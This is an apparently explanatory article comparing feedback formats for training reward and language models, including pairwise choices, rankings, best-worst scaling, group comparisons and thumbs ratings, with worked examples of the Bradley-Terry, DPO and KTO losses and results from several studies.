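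The same project collected more training data without adding responses. When annotators also marked the passages they liked and disliked, the task took 455 seconds, only 9 per cent longer. A language model rewrote each disliked passage, and the original and the rewrite formed a new training pair. One session produced 10.4 pairs on average instead of one. Most of these pairs rest on the assumption that the rewrite is better, so they aren't equivalent to ten human choices. Still, a developer whose labellers spend most of their time reading can ask them more about two answers instead of showing them four.

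Some studies of AI labellers compare rankings with pairwise choices by the number of calls to the AI model, which would mislead a developer who pays people. *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* (2025) counts one call per comparison or per ranking, and *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) gives rankings of three to five images the same number of calls as choices between two. Per call, the maximum information from a ranking of four is 4.58 times that from a pair. Per hour of a person's time, the advantage for long answers is about twofold.

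### How InstructGPT's labellers ranked answers

The best-known use of longer rankings was in training InstructGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) collected rankings for about 33,000 training prompts from about 40 contractors. They showed each contractor four to nine answers to a prompt to collect comparisons faster, since a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs.

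Labellers first scored each answer individually from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it failed to follow the instruction or contained violent content. They then saw all the answers together and ranked them by sorting them into columns from best to worst. The developers encouraged ties between answers of similar quality.

Labellers had already read and scored every answer before they ranked them, which should have made the ranking easier but also made it less independent of the scores. Someone who has just given one answer a 6 and another a 4 has a reason to rank them in that order, even if they would have preferred the second answer in a direct comparison.

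Ouyang and colleagues first shuffled the pairs from all the rankings into one dataset. In a ranking of nine, each answer appears in eight pairs, so the reward model could learn from the same text eight times in a single pass through the data. The model overfitted, learning details of the training examples that didn't help it judge new ones.

The researchers then trained on all the pairs from one prompt together and averaged their losses. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs, but the model now had to process each answer only once. It no longer overfitted, and it predicted labellers' preferences on new examples much better. Averaging also stops a ranking of nine from counting six times as much as a ranking of four, which gives only six pairs.

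They dropped tied pairs before training. If a labeller tied A with B and ranked both above C and D, the reward model learned from the other five pairs but not from the judgement that A and B were close.

### Set sizes since InstructGPT

Developers haven't settled on one set size since then. Meta's labellers compared two responses at a time for Llama 3. For *EditScore* (2025), a project on judging AI image editing, experts ranked five edited images for each input, and the researchers split the rankings into pairs. Two experts discussed each ranking until they agreed.

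*Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) describes a procedure much like InstructGPT's, but with pairs. Annotators first score each answer alone on requirements such as factual grounding, safety and format, then compare two answers side by side and choose the one they prefer overall. The individual scores can identify an unsafe answer even if it is the better of the two.

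These projects show what developers have found workable, not which set size is best.

### Picking only the best and the worst

In *best-worst scaling*, the labeller picks the best and worst items from a set, usually of four. As in the example of the four summaries, these two picks show which item is better in five of the six pairs, all except the pair of middle items.

Picking only the best and worst items works less well for longer lists. In a set of *n* items, the two picks give the order of 2*n* − 3 pairs, which is seven of the ten pairs for five items but only 15 of the 36 for nine. With four items, the labeller can find the best and worst in four mental comparisons, while a full ranking may take five.

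*Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017) compared best-worst scaling with single grades on 3,207 English words and short phrases. Crowdworkers judged how positive or negative each term was. In the rating version, 20 people scored each term from −4 to 4. In the best-worst version, people saw sets of four terms and picked the most positive and the most negative in each. There were twice as many sets as terms, so each term appeared in eight sets, and ten people judged each set. A term's score was the percentage of times people picked it as most positive minus the percentage they picked it as most negative.

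The best-worst scaling and rating versions each contained about 64,000 answers. To measure reliability, Kiritchenko and Mohammad split the answers at random into two halves, calculated scores from each half, and checked how closely the two orders matched. Over 100 repetitions, the average correlation, known as *split-half reliability*, was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings.

The difference was larger with fewer answers, and much larger for some phrases. For positive phrases with a negation, such as "nothing wrong", reliability was 0.79 with best-worst scaling and 0.17 with ratings. When workers rated 180 terms a second time, a few minutes to a few days later, they gave a different score 37 per cent of the time.

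Best-worst scaling matched the reliability of ten ratings per term with only three answers for every term in the list, or 30 per cent as many. But each answer required looking at four terms, so people saw each term 12 times on average, compared with ten times in the rating version.

That hardly matters for single words, which people read in an instant. Best-worst scaling would save time if one question took less than about 3.3 times as long as one rating. For answers that take two minutes to read, 12 readings take four minutes longer than ten, and only a long shared prompt could make up the difference. Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared the methods using equal numbers of judgments rather than equal time, and left cognitive load out of their study.

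Their scores also depended on mixing all the terms together. Any term can appear in a set with any other, so eight appearances are enough to score it quite precisely. A developer with four answers to one prompt has only one set, and one labeller's picks can only give each answer a score of 1, 0 or −1.

An experiment with an AI labeller suggests that having the labeller pick items from a set matters more than showing it more items at once. In *You are an expert annotator*, Bagdon, Karmalker and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 judge the strength of emotions in tweets and correlated its scores with human scores.

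| Format | Tweets shown together | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Score from 0 to 10 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Score from 0 to 10 for each | 4 | 0.66 |
| Comparison | 2 | 0.77 |
| Best-worst scaling | 4 | 0.78 |

Showing GPT-3.5 four tweets together improved its scores slightly, but asking it for choices instead of scores improved the correlation with human scores much more. Best-worst scaling was only marginally ahead of pairs, and it had an advantage because the human scores came from best-worst scaling with exactly the same sets of four. People could respond differently to these formats because, unlike GPT-3.5, they can tire or lose their place on a screen.

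### Comparing whole groups

Developers can also ask people to compare groups of items without ranking every item. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes an interface for training simulated robots. A chart arranges clips of the robot's behaviour by similarity. The user picks two groups of clips, removes any that don't fit, and decides which group is closer to the desired behaviour.

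One answer of this kind produces several training pairs. The program samples as many pairs as there are clips in the larger group, so a group of three and a group of five give five pairs, not all 15. When the researchers used every possible pair, training often got stuck on mediocre behaviour.

Ten people who use reinforcement learning in their work tried both this interface and ordinary pairwise comparison, and the researchers balanced the order. Each person gave feedback with each tool for 21 minutes, in seven three-minute rounds, while a robot learned to hop to the right.

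| | Pairs | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Training pairs that contradicted the true goal | 12.8% | 10.8% |
| Average reward of the trained robot | 648 | 1,043 |
| Sessions with the better robot | 3 | 7 |

Experts also produced 86.7 per cent more training pairs with groups. Labelling time was fixed, which makes this a fairer test than one that counts questions. But the program generated the extra pairs from group choices, so the experts didn't make 86.7 per cent more judgements. The paper doesn't claim that the difference in robot performance is statistically significant. If the tools were equally good, one or the other would win at least seven sessions out of ten about a third of the time.

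The experts could also choose which clips to compare, which may account for some of the improvement. In simulations where an algorithm chose the groups, comparing groups did worse than comparing pairs when both produced the same number of training pairs. When the simulated user chose the groups, the results were slightly better than with pairs, but the difference wasn't significant. Under these conditions, grouping alone helped by producing more training pairs, not by making each one more informative.

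The researchers limited the algorithm's groups to eight clips because they expected people to find larger groups difficult. Their simulated user judged each group by the average quality of its clips plus random noise, so the simulation couldn't show how the strain on people increases with group size.

### What goes wrong in long lists

The model of labelling time assumes that the labeller reads each answer once and remembers it. If the labeller rereads one long answer before each of the five mental comparisons, the ranking takes 410 seconds. The maximum is then 0.67 bits per minute, the same as for a choice between two.

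The order in which answers appear on the screen can also influence a ranking. Someone who tires halfway through a list may judge the last answers less carefully, or favour the first one. Ziegler and colleagues randomised the order when they compared finished models, so neither model benefited on average from its position. But random order doesn't remove the errors from individual labels. A labeller who leaves a drag-and-drop list untouched still submits what looks like a full ranking. InstructGPT's labellers had to move each answer from a "to be ranked" area into a column, which prevents this.

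Labellers may also choose the best answer carefully and then rush the rest. Suppose someone picks the best of the four long answers as carefully as the Plackett-Luce example assumes, but puts the other three in random order. The ranking then conveys at most 0.48 bits. Even if skipping two comparisons saves 20 seconds, the labeller provides only about 0.15 bits per minute, compared with 0.25 for separate choices. A developer who doesn't know that the lower ranks are random will also train on three meaningless pairs. Best-worst scaling avoids some of this because labellers don't have to order the middle items.

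A ranking also forces items into a single order, which may not match what the labeller thinks. A labeller may be sure that summary A is better than B and C but unable to decide whether B's missing date is worse than C's wrong cost. A *partial order* can record this by placing A above B and C without ranking B against C.

Being unable to compare two items is different from judging them equal. If B and C are equally good and D is worse than B, then D must also be worse than C, but this doesn't follow if the labeller can't compare B with C. *Non-Parametric Bayesian Inference for Partial Orders with Ties from Rank Data* (2024) presents a statistical method for recovering partial orders from noisy rankings. The method can identify pairs that can't be compared after the rankings are collected, but a developer could also let labellers leave two items unordered.

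The other items in a set can change which of two the labeller prefers, although the Plackett-Luce model assumes that they can't. *Enumerative Theory for the Tsetlin Library* (2023), a mathematical paper that uses the same model, notes widespread dissatisfaction with this assumption and cites experimental evidence against it. For example, adding C to a comparison of A and B could draw attention to B's accuracy and make B look better. If such effects are common, ranking four items at once may not give the same answers as comparing the six pairs separately.

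### Do errors grow with the size of the set?

Labellers agree less often when they judge larger sets, but this alone doesn't show that they become less careful. Ziegler and colleagues agreed with each other about 60 per cent of the time when picking the best of four texts. They agreed with hired labellers 38 per cent of the time on the sentiment of short continuations and 46 per cent on summaries. Labellers comparing pairs for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), a later OpenAI paper, agreed with each other 72 per cent of the time.

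Some of this drop is unavoidable, because people who choose at random agree half the time with two options and a quarter of the time with four. For the four summaries in the running example, two labellers who follow the formula exactly and are equally careful in both formats would agree on 72 per cent of pairs but only 40 per cent of best-of-four choices. Ziegler and colleagues agreed with each other well over 40 per cent of the time, and with hired labellers close to 40 per cent of the time. This is only a rough check, because the projects differed in their tasks and labellers, but the lower figures could be explained without assuming that people were less careful when choosing among four options.

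InstructGPT's labellers, who ranked up to nine answers at once, agreed with each other 72.6 per cent of the time. That is almost the same rate as in the summary project, although InstructGPT's labellers judged a much wider range of tasks. They had passed a screening test based partly on how well their rankings agreed with the researchers', and they graded each answer before ranking it.

Two studies that compared larger sets with pairs found fewer errors or more consistent labels in the larger sets. In the groupwise study, the error rate was two percentage points lower. *Setwise Comparison* (Sarkar, Morrison and colleagues, 2016) describes a way to label several videos together, which clinicians used on videos of patients with multiple sclerosis. Sarkar and colleagues report that it was more efficient and more consistent than comparing pairs. Seeing several patients at once may have given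 the clinicians a better idea of the range of symptoms.

The evidence against rankings comes mainly from a study by Gooding and colleagues, in which annotators agreed less when they ranked summaries than when they picked one. Annotators saw five summaries in both tasks, so the number of summaries can't explain the drop in agreement.

None of these studies measured how the error rate changes when the same people judge the same kind of item in sets of two, four and eight. A developer could measure this in a pilot with planted errors, recording the time per set and the share of pairs put in the wrong order. Suppose labellers get 75 per cent of close pairs right in separate comparisons. Under the cost model, ranking four long answers at once is better if they still get 73 per cent right, but separate comparisons are better if ranking lowers that to 65 per cent.

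## Which format trains the better model?

Fewer labelling errors should lead to a better model, but the result also depends on the *loss*, the formula that measures how badly a model's predictions fit the labels. Training adjusts the model to make the loss smaller. Single grades, comparisons and rankings each have their own losses, so a developer who switches format usually changes the loss as well as the labels, and any improvement in the model may come from the new loss.

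### A loss for each arity

For single scores, the usual loss is the squared difference between the label and the prediction. If a labeller gives summary A a 6, a prediction of 5 has a loss of 1 and a prediction of 3 has a loss of 9. For thumbs, the model predicts the chance of a thumbs-up, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the chance it gave the actual label. A model that gives summary C a 62 per cent chance of a thumbs-up has a loss of 0.48 if C gets one and 0.97 if it doesn't.

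The loss for a comparison uses the same logarithm, with the chance taken from the Bradley-Terry formula. With the hidden scores in the running example, the loss is 0.51 if the labeller picks A over B and 0.91 if the labeller picks B.

A developer can use this loss to train a separate reward model or, with DPO, to train the language model directly. DPO takes an answer's score from how much more likely the model has become to write that answer:

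$$r = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the answer, π_θ is the model in training and π_ref is a fixed copy from before this stage. If training has doubled the chance of an answer, its score is 0.69. For a labeller who preferred answer *w* to answer *l*, the loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta(r_w - r_l)\big)$$

where σ(*u*) is 1/(1 + *e*^(−*u*)), the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley-Terry formula. The developer chooses β, which is a different quantity from the labeller's rationality parameter in the earlier section.

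To train on rankings, developers can use the negative logarithm of the Plackett-Luce probability of the whole order as the loss, or split the ranking into pairs and add up the pairs' losses. The two methods have similar effects. For the ranking A, B, C, D at the hidden scores, the Plackett-Luce loss pushes A's score up with a strength of 0.49 and pushes B, C and D down with strengths of 0.06, 0.17 and 0.26. The summed loss from the six pairs pushes A up with a strength of 0.63 and the others down with strengths of 0.08, 0.25 and 0.30.

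### Where KTO gets its reference point

A thumbs-up doesn't come with a second answer to measure against. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, proposed a way to supply a reference point during training. They named the method Kahneman-Tversky optimisation after two psychologists whose *prospect theory* describes how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. With equal weight on both kinds of label, the losses are

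$$L_{\text{up}} = 1 - \sigma\big(\beta(r - z_0)\big), \qquad L_{\text{down}} = 1 - \sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r)\big)$$

The score *r* is the same as in DPO, and the reference point *z*₀ replaces the rival answer's score. In principle, *z*₀ is the average score of all the answers the model would now write, so it measures how far training has moved the model overall.

Calculating this average exactly would require generating many new answers at every step, which is slow. KTO instead takes a small batch of labelled examples and matches each prompt with the answer to a different prompt. It averages the scores of these mismatched answers, replaces a negative average with zero, and uses the result for the whole batch. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate is biased, but point out that people's reference points are biased too, because people give too much weight to what they have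 judged recently.

### One update by hand

Suppose a batch contains two examples. Summary A of the pool article has a thumbs-up and a score of 1, so the model is 2.7 times as likely to write it as before training. A summary of a football report has a thumbs-down and a score of 3. KTO swaps the two summaries, so each is scored against the other article. If the football summary now scores 1.4 and A scores 0.6, *z*₀ is their average, 1.

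The strength of the push on an example is

$$\beta\,\sigma\big(\beta(r - z_0)\big)\Big(1 - \sigma\big(\beta(r - z_0)\big)\Big)$$

and the thumb decides its direction. Let β be 0.5. A's score equals the reference point, so σ is 0.5 and the push is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.125 upwards. The football summary is 2 above the reference point, so σ is 0.73 and the push is 0.5 × 0.73 × 0.27, or 0.098 downwards. If one step added these amounts directly to the logarithms of the probabilities, A would become 13 per cent more likely and the football summary 9 per cent less likely. In a real model the two answers share the same parameters, so each push also affects the other answer.

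The reference point never changes whether KTO makes a response more or less likely. If *z*₀ were 7 instead of 1, A would still become more likely, but only by about 2 per cent. If a stricter labeller had given A a thumbs-down, KTO would have pushed it down just as hard as it pushed it up for the lenient one. KTO therefore supplies the term missing from the formula, but it can't recover the labeller's standard.

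KTO also responds less strongly than DPO to surprising labels. If the preferred answer in a pair scores 6 less than the rejected one, DPO pushes the preferred answer up with a strength of 0.48. KTO pushes up a thumbs-up answer that scores 6 below the reference point with a strength of only 0.02, about a twentieth as much. The weaker push helps if the label is a mistake. If the label is right but the example is difficult, KTO may fail to learn from it, and Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest a lower β and longer training in that case.

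### KTO against DPO

Ethayarajh and colleagues first compared KTO and DPO on seven models with between 1.4 and 30 billion parameters, using three public preference datasets. GPT-4 judged the results. When the models had not first been trained on good examples, KTO clearly beat DPO on two of the three Llama models. The methods did about equally well on the four smaller Pythia models.

In a second test, they trained another model on UltraFeedback, a dataset with AI-generated labels.

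| Test | DPO | KTO | KTO, one answer per prompt | KTO, reference point fixed at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths word problems | 40.0 | 53.5 | 50.0 | 49.5 |
| Hard reasoning tasks | 44.1 | 52.6 | 49.9 | 49.0 |
| General knowledge | 58.2 | 58.6 | 58.0 | 58.5 |
| Programming | 30.1 | 30.9 | 30.7 | 30.7 |
| Questions in several languages | 36.5 | 31.2 | 37.7 | 29.0 |

KTO's advantage came mainly from maths and reasoning, and it did worse than DPO on questions in several languages. Its estimated reference point also helped on maths and reasoning but made little difference on knowledge or programming.

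For one pair of models, workers at an annotation service also compared each model's answers with reference answers on 214 prompts. They preferred the KTO model's answer to the reference 72.9 per cent of the time, and the DPO model's 62.1 per cent of the time. The gap was smaller when GPT-4 judged, at 65.2 against 60.0 per cent.

However, nobody had given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to any of these answers. The researchers took comparisons and labelled the preferred answer as good and the rejected one as bad, which they call a naive assumption. Even when KTO used only one answer per prompt, the label usually still came from a comparison. If four summaries of a football match all got the result wrong, the best one would count as good, although a labeller who saw it alone would probably give it a thumbs-down. The experiments therefore compare two ways of using the same comparisons, and don't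 show whether a developer should collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings or comparisons.

The researchers suggest that one possible reason for KTO's success is how it handles labellers who contradict each other. Suppose 60 per cent prefer A to B and 40 per cent prefer B, but the model starts out 1,000 times as likely to write B. With β at 0.1, DPO stops after shifting the odds towards A by a factor of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, so the model still writes B about 17 times as often as A. KTO keeps shifting the odds towards A. This helps if the 40 per cent made mistakes, but not if they have a different, legitimate taste.

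KTO is still in use. *MR-Align* (2025), a method for making reasoning models more factual, builds on its single-answer labels.

### Scores and choices for the same responses

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) usually showed three to five annotators a prompt with two responses. The annotators scored each response on a five-point scale for helpfulness and other qualities, then said which was better and by how much. The researchers trained separate reward models on the scores and the preferences, starting from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and tested them on RewardBench.

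They tried three losses for the choices. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss ignores how strong a preference is. The *margin* loss subtracts 1, 2 or 3 from the gap between the scores, depending on that strength. The *scaled* loss multiplies the ordinary loss by the same number, so "much better" counts three times as much as "slightly better". If A is "much better" than D and the model already scores A 3 points higher, the margin loss is 0.69, which still pushes the scores apart strongly, while the scaled loss is only 0.15.

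| Labels and loss | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness scores | 93.0% |
| Scores for five qualities | 92.4% |
| Choices, ordinary loss | 91.5% |
| Choices, margin loss | 91.5% |
| Choices, scaled loss | 92.7% |

The best model trained on choices came within 0.3 points of the best model trained on scores. With about 3,000 test questions, chance alone could easily produce a gap of that size. Models trained on choices fell further behind when the loss ignored how strong each preference was, which suggests that the response scale and the loss mattered more than the number of items judged at once. Two five-point scores can carry up to 4.6 bits of information, compared with 2.6 for a choice with six levels and 1 for a forced choice between two items.

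The comparison is fairer than most because both kinds of label cover the same responses, but annotators saw both responses when they scored, so each could serve as a reference point for the other. This may explain why the formats agreed so much better than in the study by Bansal and colleagues. The difference between two helpfulness scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the stated preference. Even so, when two responses had the same score, annotators consistently preferred one of them 45.5 per cent of the time, as the labeller in the running example does with A and B.

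Wang and colleagues didn't match labelling time between scores and choices. They also dropped roughly 30 per cent of the pairs before training on choices, because annotators disagreed too widely or had no clear preference on average. RewardBench contains only pairs, so it doesn't measure how well a model rates a single answer. The model trained on scores gives numbers between about 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful, so a developer can discard every answer below 3. Bradley-Terry scores don't allow a cutoff like this because they have no fixed zero.

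How a developer uses the labels can matter far more than a point or two on RewardBench. On Arena Hard, a test with an AI judge, the original Llama model scored 55.7 and the best DPO version scored 52.9. Wang and colleagues also trained a version by reinforcement learning, with a reward model scoring its new answers, and that version scored 85.0. The reward model had learned from both scores and choices, so the extra labels may have contributed to the gain, but they raised the reward model's accuracy by only about a point.

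### Good-or-bad tasks and matters of degree

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) found that "ranked preference modeling" did much better than imitating good examples, while "binary discrimination" did about as well as imitation. This can look like evidence that rankings beat thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. By "binary" they meant data with two possible labels, such as computer code that passes or fails its tests, not a choice between two items.

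The experiment used pairs for both code and summaries. Each code pair contained a program that passed and one that failed, and each summary pair contained the summary people preferred and the one they rejected. The loss was also the same, and "ranked" described tasks where quality is a matter of degree. The experiment therefore shows which tasks benefit from learning what is worse as well as what is good. When every correct program is equally correct, imitating correct programs teaches most of what the model needs. There is no similar limit on how good a summary can be, and a model that imitates average summaries will write average ones.

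### Simulated labels for robots

More recent studies have compared a wider range of formats, using labels supplied by computers. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) simulated six kinds of feedback for ten tasks, such as making a robot run or a car merge into traffic. The six included scores from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, and "descriptions", which give a value to a whole group of similar situations. Each dataset had 10,000 clips or groups, so the number of items was roughly equal across types. The researchers trained a reward model on each type, used that model to train a robot or car, and repeated this five times.

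Other types of feedback matched or beat comparisons in many tasks, and descriptions generally did best. But each simulated description gave the true average reward for a group of situations, which is more precise than anything a person could provide. The researchers concede that descriptions would be hard to collect from people. Comparisons also had some advantage, because the simulator left out pairs with nearly equal rewards.

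The simulated scores came from dividing the true reward into ten equal steps, so the simulated labeller had a perfectly steady standard. The main doubt about single grades is whether people have such a standard. Metz and colleagues also added random errors, which harmed both scores and comparisons more than they harmed descriptions. But they generated the errors with a formula, and they call for studies with people to find realistic values.

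In the same study, the reward model closest to the true reward didn't necessarily train the best robot. Some reward models with a low correlation to the true reward still trained a simulated humanoid to move at a near-expert level. High accuracy on a test like RewardBench may therefore not lead to a better final system.

### Rankings from an AI model

*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (August 2026) used GPT-5.6 Luna, a model that can interpret images, to judge how close a simulated robot arm was to finishing a task. In every round of training, Luna answered four queries, each a comparison of two images or a ranking of three, four or five. The table shows how often the arms succeeded after training, averaged over five runs. For rankings, the first figure is for the Plackett-Luce loss and the second is for all pairs.

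| Query | Images per round | Open a drawer | Close a door | Press a button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair | 8 | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| Ranking of 3 | 12 | 74% / 83% | 40% / 44% | 22% / 36% |
| Ranking of 4 | 16 | 86% / 84% | 48% / 52% | 41% / 45% |
| Ranking of 5 | 20 | 81% / 89% | 54% / 47% | 26% / 7% |

According to the study's abstract, Plackett-Luce rankings matched or beat the other methods on every task for at least one list length. But on the drawer task, the best Plackett-Luce result was 86 per cent, below the 89 per cent for pairs and the 92 per cent for a pairwise method that queried the AI model twice per comparison. Choosing the best of three list lengths after seeing the results also favours rankings.

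None of the differences between the two ranking losses remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The largest difference, 26 against 7 per cent for pressing a button, had a p-value of 0.045 before correction and 0.405 after. Results also varied widely between runs. On the drawer task, arms trained with the true measure of success averaged 86 per cent, less than those trained on the AI model's comparisons.

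The study used the same number of queries for each format, so rankings of five used two and a half times as many images as pairs. When the researchers cut the budget to one ranking of three images per round, average success on the drawer task fell to 49 per cent with the Plackett-Luce loss and 55 per cent with all pairs. Individual runs ranged from complete failure to complete success.

Theory doesn't clearly show which of the two losses is better either. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* cites work by Lee, Yi and Oh, who proved that longer rankings can reduce the amount of feedback needed if the lists are well chosen. In their own tests, splitting the rankings into pairs worked better than the Plackett-Luce loss.

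### Why these labellers can't test human effort

An AI model doesn't get tired after ranking images for hours, which *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* gives as a reason to try rankings. It can still make mistakes on long lists, but they may differ from a tired person's. A simulated labeller makes only the errors that researchers program into it, so if they give rankings and comparisons the same error rate, they assume that ranking is no harder than comparing.

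The table adds the 2025 study of experts who compared single clips or whole groups of clips of a simulated robot.

| Study | Formats | Source of labels | Budget matched by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethayarajh and colleagues | Pairs, and thumbs made from them | People or an AI model | Comparisons, in the main tests |
| Wang and colleagues | Scores and pairs | People | Responses, before filtering |
| Metz and colleagues | Six types | Simulator | Clips or groups of situations |
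| *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* | Pairs and rankings | AI model | Queries |
| *Interactive Groupwise Comparison* | Pairs and groups | People | Labelling time |

Only the small study of groups of items had people label for a fixed time and then trained a system on their labels. The resulting difference in performance could have been due to chance.

### Thumbs from ordinary use

The strongest practical argument for single grades is that they are easy to collect in large numbers. A chatbot can put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under every answer, and people can click them while they use it. A comparison requires the system to write a second answer and the user to read it. Askell and colleagues fit comparisons into ordinary conversations with an interface that showed two responses and let people pick one, but this interrupts the user more than clicking a thumb button does.

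Ethayarajh and colleagues argue, without measuring it, that thumbs are cheaper, faster to collect and more abundant than comparisons. They show that training can cope with very uneven numbers of thumbs-up and thumbs-down. When they threw away 90 per cent of the good examples for one Llama model and gave the remaining ones more weight, KTO still did better than DPO trained on all the comparisons. They recommend weights that make the good examples count, in total, between 1 and 1.5 times as much as the bad ones. With one thumbs-up for every ten thumbs-down, each thumbs-up would count 10 to 15 times as much as a thumbs-down.

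These weights correct for the number of clicks but not for who clicks. Suppose 10,000 people read summary A and 80 per cent of them like it. If one in 100 satisfied readers clicks and four in 100 dissatisfied ones do, A gets 80 thumbs-up and 80 thumbs-down. If 10,000 people with the same habits read summary B and only 20 per cent like it, B gets 20 thumbs-up and 320 thumbs-down, so A still ranks higher. This kind of bias only moves the reference point δ in the first section's formula for thumbs, here by the logarithm of 4.

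The order can change when clicking habits differ between topics. Suppose football fans are keener to show approval, and 4% of satisfied readers click thumbs-up. A football summary that only half of 10,000 readers like will then get 200 thumbs-up and 200 thumbs-down, the same share as A. Many more clicks would make both shares more precise, but they would still be equal.

These experiments don't show how large such biases are in practice, because none of them used thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings that people gave an AI system in ordinary use. Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that the public datasets they used already overrepresent some groups, and that KTO with equal weights favours the majority's preferences when people disagree. If a minority also clicks less often, its views will count for even less. But Ethayarajh and colleagues also suggest that such simple ratings could make it easier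 to collect feedback from groups that labelling projects usually miss.

### Training on more than one format

Feedback from ordinary use can also prepare a model to learn from more careful labels. Askell and colleagues first trained models on large public datasets from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, where votes and reversed edits show what people thought of a text. The models then needed fewer examples to learn from smaller, more specific datasets, including human comparisons of summaries. The improvement was clear for large models with 500 or 5,000 training pairs. The plentiful data need only give the model a good start, and the later labels can correct some of its biases.

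Wang and colleagues combined scores and choices in a similar way. They trained a reward model on helpfulness scores, then trained it further on choices with the scaled loss. It reached 93.7 per cent accuracy on RewardBench, compared with 93.0 for scores alone and 92.7 for choices alone. The combined model had more labels to learn from, so the gain doesn't prove that using two formats is better than having twice as many labels in one. The order of training and the loss also mattered. Further training on choices with the ordinary loss lowered accuracy from 93.0 to 92.7 per cent.

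Averaging separate reward models is less reliable. When Metz and colleagues combined the reward models for all six kinds of feedback, the result matched the best single type on one running task but was no better than the average type on a walking task. Weighting each model by its confidence didn't consistently fix this. Their preliminary tests suggest that combining only some of the types works better than combining all six.

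Combining formats also doesn't guarantee the advantages of each. Wang and colleagues adjusted their combined model further to reach 94.1 per cent, which made it their most accurate reward model. But its scores for RewardBench answers ranged from −33.5 to 2.7, so it had lost the meaningful scale from 0 to 4. A developer who wants to choose the best answer and also reject bad ones might therefore use the model trained on scores as well.
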